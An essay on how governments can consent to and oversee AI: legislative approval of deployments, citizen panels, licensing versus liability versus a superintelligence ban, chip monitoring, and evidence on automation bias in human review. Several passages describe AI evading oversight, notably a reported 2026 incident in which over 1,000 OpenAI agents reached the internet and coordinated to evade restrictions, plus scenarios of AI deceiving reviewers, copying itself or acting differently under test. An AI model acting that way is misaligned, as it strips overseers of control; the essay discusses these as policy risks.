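The power to withdraw consent means little if the agency cannot do without the supplier. Goodwin and Salem write that Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that federal agencies already use. Programmers also use it to write software, and nobody can reliably identify that code afterwards. In the short term, Goodwin and Salem want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the Defense Department certify that it does not use AI for either. In the longer term, they want civil servants to design and develop the government's own systems.

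Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a language model. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, and published its weights and training methods. Apertus was much less capable than the leading commercial models, but many routine government tasks do not need the best model.

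Public ownership of an AI model frees a government from depending on a supplier, but it also removes the supplier's power to refuse. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department because it was a separate company. A government that owned its model would therefore need legislative approval and outside oversight at least as much as one that bought from a supplier.

### A benefits agency seeks approval

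An agency should first ask whether to use AI at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state officials skip that question and go straight to how to introduce AI. AI systems already affect decisions on food assistance, Medicaid and disability payments for tens of millions of low-income Americans.

Suppose a national agency decides a million disability claims a year and wants an AI system to handle most of them. O'Keefe's list of protected uses does not include benefits, so this example extends his procedure to them. The details are illustrative.

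The agency first publishes its reasons and compares AI with other remedies, such as a shorter form or more caseworkers. If most of the delay comes from waiting for medical records, a system that decides complete files faster will barely help, and the process should stop there.

If AI still looks worthwhile, the agency tests the system on 20,000 old claims without affecting anyone's payments. It then gives the legislature the supplier's contract, a description of the model, a staffing plan, and the rates of wrongful approval and wrongful denial for each type of disability. It publishes everything except details that would help an attacker. The legislature's technical staff check the tests. A randomly selected panel of citizens hears from claimants and caseworkers and considers how many mistaken decisions would be acceptable in return for shorter waits, a question that engineers cannot answer.

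Both chambers then vote on a bill. They amend it so that the system may approve claims but must send every likely denial to a caseworker. The approval covers two regions for two years, and any change beyond maintenance and security fixes requires another vote. Claimants learn that software handled their case and how to challenge the result. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues note in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024) that due process often requires a way to contest government decisions, and that challenges can also reveal systemic errors. An oversight body can demand the logs and suspend the system if errors exceed a limit in the law.

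A British case suggests why those protections matter. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims and gave claimants no meaningful way to object.

When the two years end, the system stops unless the legislature renews its approval. Restoring the old process is easy after a small trial, because most caseworkers still have their jobs, but it is much harder later. Suppose the legislature extends the system to the whole country, where it approves 600,000 claims a year, and the agency cuts its caseworkers from 1,000 to 400. Each caseworker decides 1,000 claims a year, and new ones need nine months of training. If the approval lapsed, 750,000 claims would arrive during those nine months and the remaining staff could decide only 300,000, leaving a backlog of 450,000.

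Keeping 700 caseworkers would halve that backlog, but it would also halve the savings on salaries. The law could instead require the agency to begin rehiring nine months before the approval expired unless the legislature had already renewed it. Under either rule, the agency would need to keep its old software and procedures in working order. In 2020 the British government was able to abandon an algorithm that had assigned school grades because teachers could still assess their own students. A benefits agency with no experienced caseworkers would have nobody to take over the work.

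### What happens when governments ask the public

People other than legislators can also give consent. Governments and companies have asked members of the public about AI, sometimes choosing them at random so that the most interested groups do not dominate.

*EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, in The Brussels Times, reports that AI was one of several subjects the European Commission's recent panel discussed. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published the results of public discussions and an open call for evidence on AI in health care. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly in 2024 about scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities.

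| Exercise | Who took part | What they wanted | What the institution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission panel | About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states | 23 recommendations, including more transparent political decisions and safer online spaces | Said the recommendations would inform its work |
| British health consultation | Participants in public discussions, and 760 people and institutions that responded to an open call | Safety checks, human oversight and monitoring after a system enters use | Passed the findings to a commission that advises the regulator |
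| Anthropic's experiment | About 1,000 people chosen to resemble the US adult population | More emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people | Trained an experimental model on the rules, and later added one principle on disability to Claude's |
| Taiwan's assembly | About 450 people, recruited through text messages to 200,000 random numbers | Verified advertisers, and platforms that share liability for scams | The legislature passed a law with similar requirements within months |

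None of these institutions had to follow the results. Taiwan's assembly came closest to changing the law, but it addressed a popular cause, and the legislature could have ignored it. The British open call attracted people and organizations already interested in the subject, so its 760 responses do not represent the public the way a random panel might.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a representative council of 100 citizens choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose from proposals by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could decline to adopt any of the three, but it would lose access to federal contracts that required one.

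The council would decide how a government's models behave, but Congress would still vote on where the government may use them. A randomly chosen group of this size can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 percent of the public favored one option, about one in seven random groups of 100 would have a majority against it, even before discussion changed anyone's mind. That is a reason to let a panel propose or delay a decision but leave the final vote to elected representatives.

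### Slow and inexpert legislatures

O'Keefe considers Congress's weakness perhaps the most compelling objection to his proposal. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September 2026 some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. To protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI after the November elections.

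Part of the objection concerns Congress's expertise, which money can improve. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and O'Keefe would create a new office to examine proposed deployments. It would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, shared nonpartisan experts, and secure computers where members could try the systems. He also notes that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations.

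Gridlock is harder to fix. Under O'Keefe's rule, a deadlocked Congress would keep AI out of protected uses, whatever the benefits. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government is already falling behind the private sector in using AI. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Pahlka (2024) told a Senate committee that whether AI improves government will not depend primarily on how much its use is constrained. Forethought favors new rules but concedes that some could slow adoption and leave a democracy weaker against foreign competitors.

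But gridlock also has consequences without a consent rule, because it leaves the president free to act alone. In June 2026 President Trump replaced a directive centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards with one directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Neither directive required a vote in Congress. The sensible compromise is a short list of protected uses, limited to those where abuse would be severe and hard to undo. For most benefits agencies, a vote on the first large deployment and on each renewal would be enough.

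Forethought suggests using the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. These bills would help enact the general rules, but they would be a poor way to approve individual systems, because members would have to accept or reject each system along with hundreds of unrelated provisions.

### Consent as a formality

Legislators who face dozens of renewals may stop reading them or rely on whatever the supplier tells them. Khan (2026) makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June, arguing that a government that merely ratifies companies' proposals does not meet the spirit of a democratic process. OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline.

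The remedy is to have approval lapse unless legislators renew it, as under a sunset clause. The law could also require new evidence at each renewal, such as the share of the benefits agency's decisions that claimants overturned on appeal. Neither would help if the agency had dismissed its caseworkers, because legislators would then renew even a bad system to keep payments going. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They recommend a few central bodies with strong powers.

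### When AI shapes the opinion it needs

The systems the public is judging could also influence its consent. AI systems have out-persuaded elite debaters in experiments, and a supplier has an interest in the result of a vote on its product. Legislative staff might use a supplier's model to summarize the proposal to buy that model. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes using AI to collect and combine public opinion on a much larger scale. This could include more people, but it would also give the software more influence over what officials hear.

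Some precautions are easy to take. A legislature can forbid its staff to use the supplier's own model to analyze a proposal, and it can publish the original comments alongside any AI summary. A citizens' panel can meet in person and question witnesses from both sides. Frazier's council would be more exposed to influence, because experts from government and industry would compile its training materials.

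These precautions control what people read during the consultation, but they don't control the opinions people bring to it after years of using chatbots and AI-ranked news. Organizers could at least measure how AI influences the panel. They could randomly assign half the members to use an AI assistant and half to work only with human experts and written evidence, then compare the two groups' votes.

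## Two opposing cases: rely on liability, or halt development

Licenses, diversity rules and consent votes would all let companies keep building more capable AI systems if they met certain conditions. Some critics think governments couldn't enforce those conditions and would do harm by trying, so they would let developers build freely and hold them liable for any damage. Others think no conditions would work once an AI system became more capable than the people supervising it, so they want the law to stop companies from building such a system.

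### The case against requiring permission

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known argument against licensing when GPT-4 was the leading model. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they point out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement. To catch them, a government would have to monitor the data centers where training happens. That works only while training needs a lot of computing power, and the amount needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller facilities in ever more countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

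The essay's example was Falcon, then one of the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download). Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days. At the cloud prices the essay quotes, that would have cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million before bulk discounts. Leading models now need far more computing power, so the figure is only of historical interest, but the trend behind it has continued.

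Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). One station his agency shut down was an ordinary laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he argues that open models make "pirate AI" just as easy. He also found that licensed broadcasters gradually got rid of the public duties attached to their licenses but kept the protection from competitors. He would still create an AI agency, but to set standards for the effects of AI products and apply them to everyone. The FCC took this approach when it checked that the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo did not cause radio interference, without telling the manufacturer how to build it.

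Kapoor and Narayanan add that licensing could make AI more dangerous by leaving a few companies in charge of it. Thousands of products would share one model's security flaws, and the license holders could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer many companies, universities and nonprofits to build and test advanced models.

### What chip monitoring could catch

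Supporters of licensing can reply that training a leading model is hard to hide. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, by Barnett's estimate, and a handful of factories make nearly all such chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects licenses for AI developers but supports them for sales of advanced chips. Each license would identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centers to count the chips, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that they stayed there, and satellites would look for undeclared sites. A chip could also detect which country it was in by timing signals from several known points, and shut down if someone had moved it without permission.

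A regulator could use the same records to find companies training without a license. Such monitoring also makes "a few years" more valuable than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. If only a few supervised companies could build a model that finds flaws in hospital software, hospitals would have those years to fix the flaws before criminals had a similar model.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that chip controls can stay narrow. US controls began in 2022 as restrictions on a small range of exports to China, and within about two years they grew into a plan to regulate large data centers everywhere. They also gave China a reason to develop its own chips. Ball worries even more about chips that would let the government inspect the computations they run, because spies could exploit the same access. He cites a Chinese intrusion into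 US phone networks through wiretap systems required by law.

That objection is much weaker against a chip that reports only its location. But a regulator could not tell from location alone whether the chip's owner was training an unlicensed model, so inspectors would still have to examine what large data centers were doing.

Monitoring does little about a model that is already public. A model that needed 100,000 chips for training can run on a few, and nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. A licensing law would need a similar rule, because it can bind the company that publishes a model but not the people who copy it.

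### Liability for misuse

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good safety practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. If someone used a model to cause serious harm, such as building a weapon of mass destruction, courts would presume that its developer was partly responsible. The developer could choose its own safeguards but would have a financial reason to keep improving them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify how large the developer's share would be or what evidence would overcome the presumption. In addition to liability, they want compulsory government tests of safeguards.

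Ball wants almost the opposite, a legal shield for developers who volunteer for outside oversight. He compares AI to the telephone, since victims of phone scams cannot sue the phone company. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and he argues that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Lawyers would also sue the richest company instead of the most careless one. For example, a Chinese startup's AI agent, Manus, ran partly on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue for any harm the agent caused.

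Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the system. If it passed the audit, people could not sue it for injuries or losses caused by someone else's misuse of its models. This protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of its models, such as when a system escapes during testing. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

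Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to shut down hospital computers and causes $800 million in damage. The table compares who would pay under current negligence law and under the proposals. Ball offers the $500 million threshold as an option for legislators.

| Rule | Who pays | Who is shielded | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | The criminal, and the developer if the hospitals prove that it was careless | Nobody in advance | A court decides what reasonable care required |
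| Presumption of partial responsibility | The criminal, and the developer for a share unless it overcomes the presumption | Nobody in advance | The developer has a reason to improve its safeguards before the next claim |
| Ball's full shield | The criminal; the hospitals and their insurers bear the rest | The certified developer, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | The private body can withdraw the certificate, and the commission can revoke the body's license |
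| Ball's shield with a $500 million threshold | The criminal, and possibly the developer, because the damage exceeds the threshold | Certified developers, for smaller incidents | The shield disappears, or the hospitals have to prove that the developer was careless |

Few criminals could pay $800 million, so under the full shield the hospitals would bear most of the loss. Ball accepts this because he expects the audits to prevent more harm than lawsuits would.

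Developers might seek certification from the most lenient private body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, and every developer that the body had certified would lose its liability shield. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It might be too blunt to use if one body had certified most of the industry, because careful companies would lose their protection along with careless ones.

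A liability shield would also give developers little reason to submit to audits if courts rarely held them responsible for misuse. The presumption of responsibility that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would give them a much stronger reason. A legislature could therefore combine the two by presuming developers responsible unless they had a certificate.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that much on prevention. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million.

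Compulsory insurance would only partly close the gap. US nuclear law requires reactor owners to carry insurance and to pay into a shared fund after a major accident, but together these provide only about $16 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay earlier, while they still have the money, by letting courts add punitive damages when a small incident could easily have been a catastrophe. This works only if smaller incidents come first and judges can estimate how much worse each might have been.

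Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help injured people. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under a federal program for people injured by vaccines. An AI compensation fund might deliver a similar share, and developers could pay into it according to the risk they pose. But a fund could not compensate people for a pandemic that killed millions, and courts could not enforce a judgment against an AI system that had escaped human control.

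### The case for stopping before superintelligence

Every limit on how people use AI depends on someone noticing a breach and being able to stop it. A reviewer has to recognize a bad recommendation, and an operator has to be able to switch the system off. An AI system better than its supervisors at planning, persuasion and hacking might deceive the reviewer or copy itself before the operator acted, and fining its owner would not restore control over it.

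Supporters of a halt cite an incident in the summer of 2026 as a warning. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The incident shows that oversight can be slow even now, but not that it is impossible, because the agents were far from superintelligent and did not permanently escape human control.

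Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause and a system of approvals.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban the development and deployment of both kinds, and a new cabinet-level department would supervise the destruction of any that existed.

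The pause would cover less capable but still advanced systems and last until the department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The Act would then work much like a licensing law, except that companies could not get permission to build superintelligence, whatever their safety record or test results.

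Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation. The Act would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress and remained in committee. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders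 claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of 33 principles published in March, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The declaration also calls for powerful systems to have an off-switch, and would bar developers from designing any system to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

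The 908 individual signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. They also want courts to hold developers liable for inadequate safety controls, and they want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

The Future of Life Institute, which helped coordinate the declaration, had already asked companies in a 2023 letter to pause for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Elon Musk signed it and later started his own AI company.

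A poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists agreed it could be safe, and 9 percent disagreed. On liability, 72 percent wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harm, while 15 percent preferred lighter oversight with legal shields, a position close to Ball's. But the organizers asked people to choose between a description that stressed human control and one that stressed speed and minimal regulation. Different wording, such as a question about delaying medical research, might have produced much smaller majorities.

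The declaration does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. A legislature would have to settle both points, and either side could exploit a vague answer. A few dissenting scientists might block superintelligence forever, or a panel with ties to the industry might declare it safe.

### Where a ban would draw the line

A more immediate problem is that the Act's definition may cover products that already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. Such a system would arguably "match" human performance, so the department might have to supervise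 its destruction. The Associated Press summarized the first of the Act's two definitions as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. That wording would be less likely to cover current products than "match or exceed".

Either definition would be hard for a regulator to apply. If an AI system outperformed most accountants and programmers but planned repairs worse than most plumbers' apprentices, the regulator would have to decide whether that counts as a broad range of tasks, and whether to compare the system with average workers or the best ones. The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

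The declaration's list of forbidden designs suggests a better approach, in which lawmakers would ban specific abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, and update the list as testing improved. Testers can check for these abilities in a sealed environment, although a capable system might behave differently if it recognized the test. Such a ban would be narrower than a ban on superintelligence, but companies would know what they had to avoid.

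### The shrinking ability to stop

Barnett argues that governments may later want to halt AI development and find that they can't. He does not call for a halt today. In the system he describes, countries would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power and move large clusters of chips into monitored data centers. They would also restrict research that made dangerous models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models.

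Timing matters because controlling a model's training is much easier than controlling its use. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, so even an honest company could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted them all. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

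Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make a halt harder and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Those five include more efficient algorithms and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts models that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous. But he thinks governments could still reverse their refusal to accept foreign inspectors.

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. But if no evidence could ever show that there was still time to wait, this reasoning would justify acting early in every year, whatever the risk. It is persuasive for precautions with small downsides but much less so for a halt with large ones.

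Most of Barnett's recommendations are low-cost precautions. Governments could require location tracking in new chips and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to allow inspections, and require developers to report new capabilities. Licensing would need many of the same measures as a halt, so a country could adopt them before choosing between the two.

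### Inspecting rivals and forgoing benefits

A halt in one country would do little if another continued. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Barnett takes this as a precedent. Research programs are harder to count than missiles, though. Inspectors would need access to military data centers and would have to be sure that no government had a secret team developing better algorithms. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, since relatively few people can advance the most capable models. He concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections now.

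Ball sees no current path to a global agreement and doubts that anyone could enforce one without worldwide surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to rely on threats instead. If one country tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centers. Such threats might work without inspectors, but a country that misread a rival's intentions could start a war.

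ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the Sanders bill, argues that a ban would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower living costs because of risks that remain largely speculative. It adds that China would keep developing AI and gain a decisive lead. Its statement doesn't estimate the benefits, but they could be large. If more capable AI would produce treatments that saved 100,000 lives a year, and a halt delayed them by five years, 500,000 people would die whom the treatments would have saved.

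Supporters of a halt can answer with similar arithmetic. The world has about 8 billion people, so a halt that reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 16,000 would prevent more deaths on average than it caused. Anyone who takes the risk seriously would consider that a small reduction. But a halt might not reduce the risk if it moved development to a country with weaker safeguards, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability of extinction.

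### Slowing down is a different proposal

In September 2026, several AI company leaders called for slower development but did not ask for a ban. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and that Sam Altman had agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

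Amodei's first step resembles Ball's private audits, except that companies would get no legal shield in return. It would not require them to stop at a particular level of ability. TechRadar draws a similar contrast between Sanders' permanent ban and OpenAI's plan to gradually raise the limit on its models' intelligence as safety techniques improve. A pacing agreement would delay superintelligence but still leave companies largely to decide when it was safe.

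Sanders and Casar give a reason to distrust such promises. In their announcement, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all committed to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claim that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That claim was not entirely fair to OpenAI, which had announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. But OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, and a law would take that choice away.

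### The facts that separate the camps

The disagreement about enforcement depends on how quickly the computing power needed to train dangerous models falls. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, which inspectors might still find. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Governments would then find it nearly impossible to enforce a license or a halt unless they also restricted research, as Barnett proposes.

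Fast progress therefore strengthens Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing, but it does not show that liability would work. A small group that trained a dangerous model on 30 chips would be hard to identify and would have little money to pay its victims. Governments would then have to rely more on defenses such as secure software and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

The camps also differ on whether the first serious failures will be small enough to learn from. Ball praises courts for adapting the law to harms as they appear, which assumes that society survives each harm and has time to adjust. Supporters of a halt fear that society might not survive the first failure of a superintelligent system. If AI incidents grow more serious gradually, liability and licensing can both improve with experience. But earlier incidents would be a poor guide if AI systems suddenly became much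 more capable, perhaps because they had begun to automate AI research.

Finally, they disagree about whether people can supervise something more capable than themselves. Ball expects private regulators to use advanced AI to write tests and monitor developers, so that oversight improves along with the technology. Supporters of a halt doubt that oversight can keep up, and they would not trust AI systems to watch one another. Researchers can study part of this question now by planting errors in a stronger system's work and having a weaker AI system or a non-expert check it. If the checkers found fewer of the errors as the gap in ability widened, the case for a ceiling would strengthen.

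## Whether human review keeps people in control

Human review requires a person with authority to change an AI output to examine it before or after it takes effect. Most restrictions on AI in critical sectors depend on human review because they are based on the assumption that whoever signs a decision controls it. Researchers have tested that assumption by planting errors in AI advice and measuring how often professionals catch them. Professionals miss many of the errors, especially when checking takes effort, but catch more when they have information of their own.

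Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human review. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. When people overrode an algorithm, they often made the decision worse. The policies also let agencies and vendors adopt flawed systems and leave frontline staff to take the blame. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should show evidence that its form of review works and then get public approval. Researchers have since run experiments with language models, and a few trials have measured how the decisions affected people.

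### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

Experiments in breast screening have measured both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. In a 2026 study of omissions,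 ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cases that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without its prompts and 39 percent with them.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see, so they do not show how often patients come to harm. But rarer errors may be harder to catch. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of a more accurate AI system could therefore miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

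People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

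Professionals outside medicine also have trouble telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research center, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. The professionals often rejected the recommendations, but they followed 55 percent of them whether the system was fair or discriminatory. In its account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

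An experiment at Stanford University found a similar gap between confidence and results in software. Neil Perry and colleagues asked 47 people to solve security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant was an early OpenAI model, so the size of the effect is out of date. Replacing the human reviewer with an AI may not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* describes similar deference in language models that audit code with a conventional scanning program.

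Some of the research probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and earned more by finishing quickly. Three studies found the bias among experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. Still, the radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts at a familiar task, and when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced gave wrong ratings more than half the time.

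### Time pressure and misplaced blame

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction required extra effort.

Employers can create the same effect without intending to. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register of government algorithms. The entry for one tool emphasizes that a caseworker has the final say, but one participant pointed out that it leaves out the caseworkers' working conditions. A caseworker who disagreed with the software might be short of time and have to justify the decision in a report that quality assurance staff would then check. Green made a similar point about workload to the Financial Times, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).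 One remedy is to require a short reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, so that agreeing no longer takes less work.

A reviewer who had no real chance to intervene may still take the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, although federal investigators also faulted the company for failing to supervise its operators. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

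Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. A fairer rule would tie responsibility to control. If a hospital gave its doctors 30 seconds to check each recommendation, the hospital should be responsible for the errors a longer check would have caught.

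### Reviewing 600 actions an hour

Suppose an agency's AI system takes 600 actions an hour, and a proper check of each one takes two minutes. That is 1,200 minutes of checking every hour, so the agency would need 20 reviewers on duty. If the system ran day and night, it would need 84 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for breaks or holidays. With five reviewers on duty, each action would get 30 seconds of review.

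An agency that can't afford this will probably check fewer actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves every decision, a person "on the loop" steps in when something looks unusual, and a person "over the loop" reviews overall performance. If the agency samples 5 percent of actions at random, one reviewer can check the 30 sampled actions in an hour, but the agency is then measuring the quality of decisions instead of approving them.

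The table below is based on the assumptions that 1 percent of actions are wrong, or six an hour, that reviewers notice 60 percent of the errors they look at, and that 2 percent of actions are high-stakes, such as cutting off a payment. In the third design, each high-stakes action gets a ten-minute check before it takes effect.

| Design | Reviewers on duty | Errors caught per hour, out of six | Share of high-stakes errors caught |
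|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 20 | 3.6 | 60 percent |
| Check a random 5 percent | 1 | 0.18 | 3 percent |
| Check every high-stakes action and 5 percent of the rest | 3 | 0.25 | 60 percent |

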